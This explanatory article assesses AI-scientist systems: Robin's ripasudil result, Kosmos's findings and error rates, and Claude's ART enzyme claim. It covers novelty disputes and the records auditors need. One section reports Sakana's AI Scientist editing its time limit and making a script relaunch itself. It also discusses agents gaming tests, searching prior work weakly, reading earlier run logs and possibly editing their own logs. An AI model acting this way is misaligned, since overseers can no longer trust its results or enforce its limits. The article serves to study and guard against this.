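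Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions. In the preprint, they confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The size matters because a drug developer might pursue a 7.5-fold effect and ignore a 1.75-fold one. Running the same agent ten times only partly protects against such errors.

It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632. The researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer treatment, but they still take ripasudil's result as evidence that Robin can refine its hypotheses from feedback. This evidence is thin, because another ROCK inhibitor is an obvious candidate once one has worked, and Robin might have included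 ripasudil in a second list even without the first results. Zitnik argues that agents in biomedicine have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Two rounds are too few to show whether Robin can do so.

The number of drugs tested is also slightly unclear. Ghareeb and colleagues describe five treatments in the first round and ten in the second, but their methods section lists 21 compounds, and Rodriques and colleagues give ten for the first round. Testing more drugs makes it more likely that a useless one appears to work by luck. That probably didn't happen here, because two drugs of the same class worked and earlier experiments had pointed in the same direction.

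### Was the idea obvious?

Those earlier experiments also weaken the claim to novelty. Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry AMD before. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was sceptical. He thought even FutureHouse accepted that specialists would already have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful.

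Much of the idea was already in print. Researchers had proposed ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and for other retinal diseases. In 2021, Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann reported that blocking ROCK could restore phagocytosis in RPE cells that lacked an important receptor. The Robin preprint cites this work, and Finnemann co-wrote the *Nature* version, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues' *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (2026). *The interplay of autophagy and oxidative stress in the pathogenesis and therapy*, a review of treatments for retinal degeneration, mentions ripasudil itself, but it cites a rodent study on protecting nerve fibres and does not present the drug as a treatment for dry AMD.

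FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD, and that its scientists would have struggled to reach the hypothesis without their agents. White was pleased that people called the idea "obvious in retrospect", because it meant they believed it. FutureHouse also conceded that the result was not a "move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's move that surprised expert Go players in 2016.

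Both sides can be right, because the step from the published findings to ripasudil was short, but researchers often leave short steps untaken for years. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Scientists understood how it acts on its target by 2010, but did not discover until about ten years later, through a large screening experiment, that the same action could protect hearing. If a machine can find many such connections cheaply, it will be useful even if each one looks obvious afterwards. Ripasudil is one example, so it can't show how often Robin would succeed.

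The *Nature* version has a stronger claim to novelty because of KL001, an experimental compound that affects the cell's daily clock. Robin proposed that changing this clock could increase phagocytosis, and Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal of this mechanism. The preprint listed KL001 among its compounds but did not discuss it in the main text. KL001 has never been given to a person, so it is much further from use than ripasudil.

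### What a patient would still need

The later work addresses one weakness of the preprint by including validation in primary human RPE cells, which researchers take from human tissue instead of a long-established line. Another test should replace the bacterial beads with the fragments that RPE cells normally encounter, because a drug could improve the uptake of one but not the other.

Researchers would then need to find out whether a safe dose reaches the right cells. The RPE lies at the back of the eye, while eye drops for glaucoma mainly need to work at the front. Ripasudil's safety record helps, but it comes from glaucoma patients at glaucoma doses. *Integrative Landscape of Dry AMD Pathogenesis, Models, and Emerging Therapeutic Strategies* describes intermediate models that could help test efficacy and toxicity, such as lab-grown retinal tissue and chips that combine several types of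 retinal cell.

After that, someone would have to show that stronger phagocytosis slows the loss of sight. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the *Nature* papers, says that Robin's proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Dry AMD usually progresses over years, so a convincing trial would probably be slow.

### Why long runs lose the thread

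Robin could take only a limited number of steps because a language model can consider only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. Every paper an agent reads and every result it prints takes up space in that window. Eventually the earlier material no longer fits, and the agent may repeat a failed analysis or lose track of why it began one. Mitchener and colleagues add that Robin's agents shared little of their context with one another.

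Kosmos keeps its findings outside the context window, in a world model that all its agents share. A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset, and the system then works in cycles:

1. It gives up to ten tasks to copies of two agents, one for data analysis and one for literature searches. The copies work in parallel.
2. It adds a summary of each result to the world model.
3. It queries the world model to decide on the next tasks.
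4. When it judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports, linking each statement to a paper or to the code behind it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 200 tasks generates 100,000 tokens (pieces of words). The total would be 20 million, far more than a model can process at once, while summaries of 400 tokens each would total only 80,000. A shared world model therefore helps the system keep track of earlier work, but its summaries omit details, and a mistaken summary can mislead every later task that relies on it.

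A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours and 20 cycles. On average, it includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, almost ten times as much code as Robin. At launch, Edison charged $200 per run. Scientists who tried the system estimated that a full run was equivalent to about six months of their own work.

The same scientists reported that the number of valuable findings grew roughly in proportion to the number of cycles, up to 20. This suggests that Kosmos can stay on course for 20 cycles. But in Edison's announcement of Kosmos, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warn that Kosmos is more likely to follow spurious correlations in longer runs, and they expect the value of a run might eventually fall with length. They often run Kosmos several times on the same objective, because different runs explore different lines of research.

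### Seven findings

| | Finding | Data supplied | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooling makes mouse brains recycle more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Chemicals in the brains of 17 mice | Rediscovery of an unpublished result |
| 2 | Humidity during heating is the main influence on the efficiency of perovskite solar cells | Sensor readings from manufacturing | Rediscovery of a result published after the models' training data ended |
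| 3 | The number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few neurons have very many | Eight wiring maps from five species | Rediscovery of a result that may have been in the training data |
| 4 | The protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle | Public genetic data | New support for an existing idea |
| 5 | A DNA variant may protect against type 2 diabetes through the gene SSR1 | Public genetic and gene-activity data | New support for an existing idea |
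| 6 | In Alzheimer's disease, the material around neurons declines after the protein tau builds up inside them | Proteins from the neurons of ten patients | New method of analysis |
| 7 | Vulnerable neurons may lose protection against removal as they age | Gene activity in mouse brains | New proposed mechanism |

Edison describes the last four as novel contributions, but the technical report classifies only the seventh as a discovery that human researchers had not made.

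The rediscoveries show that Kosmos can analyse data competently. In the first, its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals matched the original team's almost perfectly ($R^2=0.998$). But both analyses used the same data, so this agreement can't show that the biological explanation is right. Kosmos was also instructed to look for the metabolic changes that protect a cooled brain, which narrowed the search considerably.

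The third rediscovery is weaker. When Mitchener and colleagues repeated it with models trained before the original preprint appeared, they got the same main results, so memorisation is a less likely explanation. But Kosmos wrongly rejected the similarity between species, and some of its fits gave nonsensical averages that the researchers had to leave out of the comparison.

Finding 5 shows how a long analysis can collect weak evidence. Kosmos created a score to rank 7,925 genetic variants, picked the top one and tested whether any of 12 proteins that control gene activity linked it to nearby genes. One did, with a p-value of 0.042. If that figure wasn't corrected for multiple tests and the 12 tests were independent, there is about a 40% chance of at least one p-value that low even with no real effect. Other evidence for SSR1 is much stronger, including an independent genetic analysis in which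 it was the only gene in the region with a clear link to diabetes.

Finding 7 best shows Kosmos using one result to choose its next analysis. Kosmos first compared neurons from the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease strikes early, with more resilient neurons. The gene Atp10a stood out, and its activity fell with age. Atp10a makes a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos checked whether other flippases compensated for the loss and found that nine others had declined too. It then proposed that one of these fats appears on the outside of the cell and acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells.

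Researchers found the same pattern, with smaller changes, in another group's mouse data, and a similar pattern in human data from an early stage of Alzheimer's disease. All of this evidence concerns gene activity. Confirming the mechanism requires showing that the fat appears on the neurons' surface and that microglia remove those neurons as a result. Edison said in November 2025 that laboratory tests of this and other findings were under way.

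### How new is the SOD2 finding?

For finding 4, Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. Suppose each copy of a variant raises the level of SOD2 in the blood by 0.5 units and lowers a scan measurement of heart scarring by 0.1 units. The estimated effect of SOD2 is then

$$\frac{-0.1}{0.5}=-0.2$$

per unit of protein. People inherit variants more or less at random, so their habits are unlikely to explain the difference. But the method assumes that the variant affects the heart only through SOD2. If it also acts by another route, the estimate is wrong.

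Kosmos estimated an effect of −0.231, and a human analysis of the same data gave −0.258. The negative sign means that more SOD2 goes with less scarring, even though the technical report's heading calls SOD2 a "driver" of scarring. In each analysis, 32 proteins passed the significance threshold, and 31 of them were the same in both.

Edison counts this among the novel contributions, but there are good reasons to dispute that. Mouse studies had already documented SOD2's role in heart scarring, and an earlier human study had reported a correlation between SOD2 levels and scarring. Kosmos was also instructed to use particular software packages, following a method that a human team had recently developed. That team was still writing up its own analysis, which also ranked SOD2 first.

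Mitchener and colleagues reply that the earlier human study showed correlation and not causation. Showing causation is a real advance if the method's assumptions hold, but the newer human analysis made the same advance. The explanation is more clearly Kosmos's own. It suggested that SOD2 in the blood might affect the heart through blood pressure and the lining of blood vessels, an idea Mitchener and colleagues consider new. It also proposed that a variant disrupts a particular binding site near the end of the gene's message, but current databases predict no such site there. Finding 4 is best described as a successful reproduction of a new human analysis, with some untested ideas added.

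### Are the statements in the reports correct?

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked experts to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. They classed a statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find evidence for it in the literature, and as refuted if their own work gave a different result. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

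| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| From the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The low score for interpretations is the most important result, because a report's main conclusion is usually an interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues attribute it to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Only 19 of the statements were interpretations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. All 102 statements came from three reports, so the overall figure is less certain than the number of statements suggests.

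Errors accumulate when a conclusion depends on several statements. Suppose that three statements must all be true, and that each is right 79.4% of the time independently of the others. The chance that the whole chain holds is

$$0.794^3\approx0.50$$

A conclusion that depends on one analysis, one claim from the literature and one interpretation has a $0.855\times0.821\times0.579$, or about 41%, chance of having all three right. A typical Kosmos discovery contains 25 claims, and about five of them would be wrong at the average error rate. Some of those errors will be harmless, since not every claim supports the conclusion.

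Statements aren't independent when they share a source of error. If someone has swapped the labels of the treated and untreated samples, every statement about the treatment's effect may be wrong. If the three statements are always right or wrong together, the chain holds 79.4% of the time. If no two errors ever occur together, the chain fails $3\times20.6\%=61.8\%$ of the time and holds 38.2%. Real chains probably fall between these extremes, and often on the side of shared errors, because an interpretation of a false result is likely to be false too.

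When errors share a cause, the whole chain of statements is more likely to be correct than if the errors were independent. But agreement between the statements is less reassuring, as it is between repeated experiments that use the same batch of reagents. A reader with limited time should therefore check the data first, then the few statements the conclusion depends on.

The links to code and papers make such checks possible, but checking still takes an expert a lot of time. The 79.4% figure also doesn't measure whether Kosmos chose worthwhile analyses. According to Mitchener and colleagues, Kosmos sometimes invents measures that are statistically sound but hard to interpret.

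### What Kosmos could not do, and what has changed

Kosmos starts after someone has designed an experiment, performed it and prepared the data. In November 2025 it could handle datasets of up to about 5 GB, much less than the average task in BixBench3 requires. It analysed images and raw sequencing files poorly, and it couldn't fetch public data to check a result. Scientists could not intervene during a run. In preliminary runs for findings 1, 4 and 5, small differences in how the data was prepared led Kosmos to different results.

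In *Announcing Edison Advances*, White, Skarlinski and Hinks (2026) report that Edison's research staff have since directed Kosmos to work in an "autoresearch" style, in which an agent typically changes a program, measures the result and keeps the improvements. The staff and Kosmos together built a leading model for reading diagrams of molecules in patents, a tedious but important job in drug discovery. White and colleagues call this an AI Scientist "autonomously speeding up one small part of drug discovery", although by their own account staff directed the work.

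This extends Kosmos from analysing a finished dataset to improving software, where a test score can show fairly quickly whether a change helped. The July 2026 announcement does not mention larger datasets, steering during a run or physical experiments, so anyone planning to use Kosmos for laboratory research should check those limits first.

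## Checking whether a finding is true, new and the AI's own

People have disputed how new Robin's ripasudil result, Kosmos's SOD2 finding and Co-Scientist's answer about gene transfer were. Such disputes easily become muddled because "an AI discovered this" means that the finding is true, that nobody had made it before, and that the AI made it rather than the people who wrote the prompt and picked the result. A claimed discovery can be strong on one of these points and weak on another, so reviewers should examine each separately.

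| Question | What would settle it | Signs of a weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Another laboratory repeats the result with controls that rule out the obvious alternatives, and the developers report every proposal they tested | One team did all the work, nobody counted the failures, or the finding's name promises more than the experiments showed |
| Is it new? | Specialists search the published work and find nothing equivalent, and dated files resolve any claim about unpublished work | The claim to be first rests on the AI's own search, or specialists recognise the finding at once |
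| Is it the AI's? | The full prompt, the data and a log of every human choice, plus repeat runs without the help that people may have given | The developers describe the human role differently in different places, or publish only part of the prompt |

### A repeat array in viral DNA

The enzyme system announced in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) is a good case to try this on. Claude found a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, whose gene sits beside a long array of repeating DNA. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

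Repeated DNA sequences attract attention because of CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses. Bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA between the repeats and copy them into RNA, which guides an enzyme to cut matching DNA. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd run of repeats and later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

Ordinary software is bad at noticing such oddities. It looks for relatives of known systems and sorts them by features that people chose in advance, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint on ART. A human expert can spot something unexpected but can't read through a database that covers 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.

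About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20 that seemed worth a closer look. They wrote a report on each for people to read. One agent noticed repeats while examining the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a phage. Zhang Mengran's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, adds that the agent then compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before submitting the system for human review.

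ART has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring partner gene and an array of units about 200 DNA letters long. It occurs mainly in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work and found that when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs.

### Is it true?

The announcement bundles together claims that have very different support:

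| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene | Anyone can check this by computer from the DNA sequence |
| The array produces distinct RNAs during infection | Anthropic's own experiments |
| The enzyme is active | Nobody has shown this |
| The enzyme uses the array's RNAs | The layout suggests it, but nobody has tested it |
| The system helps the phage in some way | Its function is unknown |
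| The system can edit genes | None |

Two unrelated stretches of 200 letters almost never match, so the repeats did not arise by chance. A more serious possibility is that an ordinary repeat happens to lie next to the gene. If this were true of one reverse transcriptase in 10,000, a survey of 200,000 would contain about 20 such coincidences, and agents looking for unusual examples would probably pick them out.

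Finding the same arrangement in distantly related phages would be much better evidence, since evolution tends to separate neighbouring genes that don't work together. Yoon and colleagues describe a whole family of these enzymes with a dedicated partner gene, which suggests a real system. The RNA results also support this. Phages copy a lot of their DNA into RNA during an infection, so high activity alone would be weak evidence, but distinct units suggest that something starts or cuts the RNA at regular points.

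An obvious next experiment is to disable the enzyme with a small mutation and compare the RNA, DNA and phage growth with the normal version's. Another control would be to delete the array and leave the enzyme intact. If neither change had any effect, the idea that the two work together would look much weaker.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the preprint's six authors all work at Anthropic. The preprint appeared on 11 October on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. When Anthropic updated its announcement on 28 October, the summary still described the function as unknown.

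The main thing missing is therefore independent replication, though it rarely gives a plain yes or no. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a genetic effect that researchers reported in 2011. A later study of people with pre-diabetes did not find the effect, and an analysis that pooled five groups then found a real but smaller one. First estimates of an effect are often too large, and picking the most striking of thousands of candidates makes this more likely.

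A judge should also ask what happened to the other 19 reports, because their fate matters a lot for how useful the method is. It has little bearing on whether ART is real, since the repeats are either in the DNA or not. If 15 of the 20 were interesting, a laboratory could follow up every report from such a search, but if ART was the only one, experts would have to sort through many reports for each find. Anthropic's protein-binder campaign is easier to judge because its reported results cover all 1,320 designs with usable data, including the 966 that did not bind.

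### Is it new?

A search for earlier work has to cover what people have published, what specialists know but have not published, and what is in private files. Published work is the easiest to check, but searching for the enzyme by name won't help because Anthropic invented the name. Someone has to search by DNA sequence and then read papers that may mention the enzyme only in a supplementary table.

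Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies of a jumbo phage had already identified one part of ART, the reverse transcriptase. It claims only that Claude appears to be the first to connect the reverse transcriptase with the array and the partner gene. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also acknowledged that a Stanford team had previously found a system similar in some ways to ART.

The larger dispute was over unpublished work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying, "we were aware of these repeats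 more than one year ago". His team used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worried that this material had helped train later versions.

Mestre gave CNN further details for Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. As Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarises them, he had kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. He calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search drew on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

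Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment, but it had already said in a statement that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The statement directly addresses the worry about training, though outsiders can't check it. It does not contradict Mestre's claim to have seen the repeats first, because his work was unpublished.

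Priority and copying are separate issues. Mestre may well have found the array first and Claude may have found it independently, as often happens when two groups study the same data. Different evidence would settle each:

- For priority, a neutral specialist could compare Mestre's dated drafts with the preprint. The drafts would need to describe the array and its link to the enzyme, not just the enzyme.
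- For copying, an outside auditor could search Claude's training data for "jumbotrons" and for distinctive passages from the drafts.
- Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything. If that model found the array, his notes were not necessary, though this would not prove that the original model had never seen them.

Kosmos's developers ran a check of this last kind when they repeated one rediscovery with older models.

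Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *New York Times*, "Many of us know about these systems." He may have meant only the enzymes, which would add little to what Anthropic had conceded, or the enzymes together with their repeats, which would badly damage the claim to novelty. On the evidence so far, the link between enzyme and array had probably not been published, but some researchers who work on these enzymes probably knew about it.

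### Is it the AI's?

State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* proposes a useful standard for judging whether a finding is the AI's own. People may choose the broad domain and provide physical access to a laboratory, but they "cannot quietly supply the central idea". The AI must drive the hypothesis, the design or execution of experiments, the analysis and the paper.

The central idea about ART is that the repeats and the enzyme belong together, and there is decent evidence that this idea came from Claude. In the session's transcript, an agent called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular" and wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". Yoon and colleagues also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. These signals help explain how the agent noticed the repeats, but not why it judged them interesting. That judgement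 could have come from general knowledge of CRISPR, a hint in the prompt or something more specific in its training.

The scientists did much of the narrowing themselves by naming reverse transcriptases in the prompt. That choice reduced 1.9 billion protein clusters to some 200,000 enzymes, a factor of roughly 9,500. The agents then reduced the 200,000 to 20, a factor of 10,000. This comparison is crude, partly because it mixes clusters with individual enzymes and partly because any biologist can name an enzyme family. But this family was also a promising choice because, as Yoon and colleagues note, bacterial reverse transcriptases often have partner proteins and RNAs encoded beside them. Experts therefore had reason to expect that the neighbouring DNA would be worth examining.

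People also contributed after the search, and Anthropic's accounts of this differ. According to Bot Mutiny, the announcement limits the scientists' involvement to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The preprint describes a search phase without human intervention, then one in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei wrote that Claude "mostly, though not entirely" found the system. The preprint's account is the most specific and probably the most reliable.

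Expertise can enter even earlier, through training. Anthropic says one team handles everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. There is nothing wrong with that, but someone judging whether the finding was Claude's own would want to know whether the training included examples of enzymes next to repeats.

Outside biologists disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems excel at "grunt work" if specialists direct them, and pointed out that most of the preprint's authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought there had been a real shift, because an agent took a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. But he added that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

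A more basic objection is that nobody has discovered anything yet. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what it does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary because they show neither gene editing nor a mechanism. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT who reviewed the preprint for Anthropic, was more positive and found the link between the enzymes and the repeats "genuinely intriguing".

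The objection is a little too strong, because CRISPR also began as an unexplained repeat, and biologists now count that observation as part of its discovery. Still, "Claude noticed an unexplained pattern that people had asked it to look for in a general way" describes ART better than "Claude autonomously discovered an enzyme system". ART falls short of State of AI Report's standard because people directed the later analysis and no independent group has validated the result.

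Anthropic could run the same search ten times and count how often ART reaches the final 20. If it appears in nine runs, the method is dependable, but if it appears in only one, the original result was largely due to luck. To test how much the prompt mattered, Anthropic could then remove any sentence that might have pointed towards repeats and run the search again.

### When a run succeeds by a shortcut

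A run can also appear to succeed because the agent changed the conditions of the test. The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in August 2024, writes and runs machine-learning experiments and drafts papers about them. Sakana reported that when some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, it changed a script so that the script kept launching itself.

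Whether a longer time limit invalidates a result depends on what the limit was for. If Sakana only wanted to save money, the result may still be correct, even though the AI didn't follow instructions. But a time limit is often part of a fair comparison. Suppose a new training method and the standard method both reach 80% accuracy after an hour. If the AI then extends the limit to three hours for the new method only, and that method reaches 84%, the paper would report a four-point improvement that comes entirely from the extra time.

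Such behaviour doesn't require any intention to deceive. An agent that has to complete an experiment can succeed by editing the file that stops it, if it has access to that file. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems producing surprising solutions, and describe how a system can satisfy the letter of a task without doing what people wanted. They also argue that the same tendency can lead to real discoveries if people define the objective well and verify the results rigorously. It is therefore better to enforce time limits and scoring with separate software that the agent can't edit than to tell the agent to avoid anything unexpected.

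The easiest shortcut for an agent searching for new biology is to search poorly for earlier work. An agent that has to report something novel can find a new system, or it can search the literature so narrowly that a known one looks new. Its report will sound equally confident in either case. Agents may also find an existing answer, as some did in ARIA's tests when they tried to read the logs of earlier runs.

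### The records an auditor needs

A finished paper hides most of these problems, so an auditor needs records from the run itself:

| Record | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Every prompt and later human message, with its time | What people supplied, and when |
| The model's version and the date its training data ended | Whether it could have seen the answer in training |
| Every file, paper and web page that the agents opened | Whether the answer was among them |
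| Every run, including crashed and abandoned ones | How many attempts lie behind the result |
| The full list of candidates, with who rejected each one and why | How much of the selection people did |
| The literature searches, with their exact wording and results | How hard the system looked for earlier work |
| The code as it ran, every change to it, and running times from a separate clock | Shortcuts such as a longer time limit |
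| Raw measurements, sample labels and the bench workers' notes | Swapped samples and missing controls |

Software outside the agent's control should write these logs, because an agent that can edit its time limit may be able to edit its records too. Transcripts of the agent's reasoning are useful but not sufficient, because a model may not write down what led it to an answer. The auditor should check the model's explanation against the files it opened and the code it ran.

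Nobody can read everything. The preprint counts 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, which would be about 160 million words of ordinary English, or more than five years of full-time reading for one person. An auditor should start with the session that produced the central claim, find the first mention of the repeats, and check everything the agent had seen by then. A random sample of the other sessions can reveal widespread problems. If a fraction $f$ of sessions contains a shortcut, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one is approximately

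$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a shortcut occurs in 5% of sessions, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one session with the shortcut. A shortcut that occurred only once would probably not be in the sample, so the central session needs to be read in full.

Developers can publish much of the evidence an auditor needs. For the protein-binder campaign, Anthropic released its prompts, the computer models of the designs and all the laboratory data. That is a good precedent, although an auditor could not learn from those files alone what the agents read or which designs they discarded.

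Scientists can also protect their claims to unpublished work. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. A doctoral student can publicly post the hash of a draft, with a reliable date, without revealing the contents. If a company later announces the same finding, the student can produce the draft, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the same draft existed on that date.

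## Why begin with biology: the arguments and the objections

FutureHouse gave several reasons in 2023 for starting with biology. Some are reasons to think that biology matters most, and others that an AI Scientist would work well there. These claims are separate, since cancer could be the most important problem in science and still be a poor first subject for automation.

### Benefit

Rodriques called biology the science "most likely to advance humanity in the coming decades" because of its effects on medicine, food and climate. He did not compare it with any other science, but the need is large. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) puts deaths from cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, at 1.4 million a year.

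The argument also requires that more research would reduce such deaths, and that an AI Scientist could do some of that research. A little evidence supports the second point. Before the liver experiments with Co-Scientist, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidate drugs himself, and neither helped in tests on human liver cells. Two of the three drugs Co-Scientist proposed did help. But if two of the five drugs work, chance alone would put both among Co-Scientist's three about 30% of the time.

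The strongest objection, which Mahajan makes in *AI After Drug Development*, is that finding drug candidates is not the bottleneck on new treatments. Clinical trials, for example, take years however quickly someone proposes the drug. Rodriques told Freethink that many of biology's inventions never reach the clinic, but he blamed this partly on the difficulty of telling which insights matter. If he is right, an AI Scientist could help by choosing better targets, so that fewer drugs fail. That would require better predictive validity, which a longer list of candidates wouldn't provide.

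FutureHouse now describes its mission as accelerating science that improves human health, without mentioning food or climate. That is easier to defend, since its published results are mostly relevant to medicine.

### Scale: how a pooled screen works

Rodriques's second argument was that biologists can now test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses in one experiment. The best example is a pooled genetic screen, in which researchers turn down thousands of different genes in one mixed population of cells. It works like this:

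1. Researchers make a library of guides, which are short pieces of RNA that each match one gene.
2. They use a virus to deliver the library to millions of cells, so that most cells receive guides for only one gene.
3. Inside each cell, a disabled CRISPR enzyme follows the guide to its gene and turns the gene down without cutting the DNA.
4. About a week later, the researchers sequence the RNA in each cell. This reveals which guide the cell received and how active its other genes are.
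5. Software groups the cells by guide and compares each group with control cells, whose guides match no gene.

In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) turned down each of 9,866 genes in a line of leukaemia cells and measured the effect on the activity of other genes. Including two smaller screens, they analysed more than 2.5 million cells, typically over 100 per gene. Turning down a gene clearly changed the activity of others for 2,987 of 9,608 genes (31.1%), compared with 1.9% of the controls. At that error rate, chance would explain at most about 180 of the 2,987.

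The screen also helped show what unfamiliar genes do. If turning down two genes changes a cell in similar ways, the genes probably work together. Replogle and colleagues picked ten poorly understood genes whose effects resembled those of genes involved in building ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. In follow-up experiments, nine of the ten disrupted ribosome production when turned down.

This is good evidence that biology has reached at least the lower end of the scale Rodriques described. It is weaker evidence that biologists need a machine to generate hypotheses, because the researchers did not have to think of 9,866 separate ones. They asked the same question about every gene active in the cells. The harder thinking came afterwards, when they had to interpret thousands of results.

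Choosing hypotheses matters more once researchers study combinations of genes. The same 9,866 genes form about 49 million pairs, and testing every pair with 100 cells each would take 4.9 billion cells, nearly 2,000 times as many as in the whole study. A system that picked the most informative pairs would therefore be valuable.

The main objection to relying on screens is that their results depend on the cells used. Replogle and colleagues compared leukaemia cells sampled at six and eight days, and the effects of turning down a gene had a typical correlation of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between the leukaemia cells and a line of retinal cells was only 0.23. A hypothesis that holds in one type of cell may therefore fail in another, and even more easily in a patient. A more recent study, *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation*, partly addresses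 this by screening stem cells from many donors, though stem cells differ from the tissues in which most diseases develop.

Most screens also measure much less than this one. As *A genome-wide atlas of human cell morphology* explains, researchers usually have to choose between testing the whole genome and measuring each cell in detail. A typical genome-wide screen records only something simple, such as whether the cells survive, which reveals little about why a gene matters.

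### Effort

There are about 20,000 human genes and thousands of diseases, and FutureHouse argues that there are too few scientists to study them all thoroughly.

The best evidence comes from Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, who counted how many of the genes flagged by large experiments received attention in print:

| Experiments | Studies | Genes flagged | Named in the studies' titles or abstracts | Named in those of later papers citing them |
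|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR screens | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 19 |
| Measurements of gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 692 |

An abstract has no room for hundreds of genes, so counting only the genes named in abstracts exaggerates the neglect of the rest. But the named genes were already much better studied than the others, so scientists were not picking them at random.

This suggests that biologists leave many results unexplored, but does not establish that lack of effort is the reason. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* reports that 5% of human genes account for half of the publications, and estimates that studying every gene sufficiently would take at least five decades at the current pace. If scientists prefer familiar genes, ten times as many scientists might write ten times as many papers about the same 5%.

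Richardson and colleagues found that papers on less popular genes tend to receive more citations, so fear of being ignored isn't a good reason to prefer popular ones. Practical difficulty may be a better reason. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most-studied genes with a sample from the less-studied half. The typical activity of the less-studied genes was about a quarter as high, and more of that activity was confined to particular tissues. Such genes are probably harder to study in standard cell lines, and an AI that reads faster won't make them easier to study.

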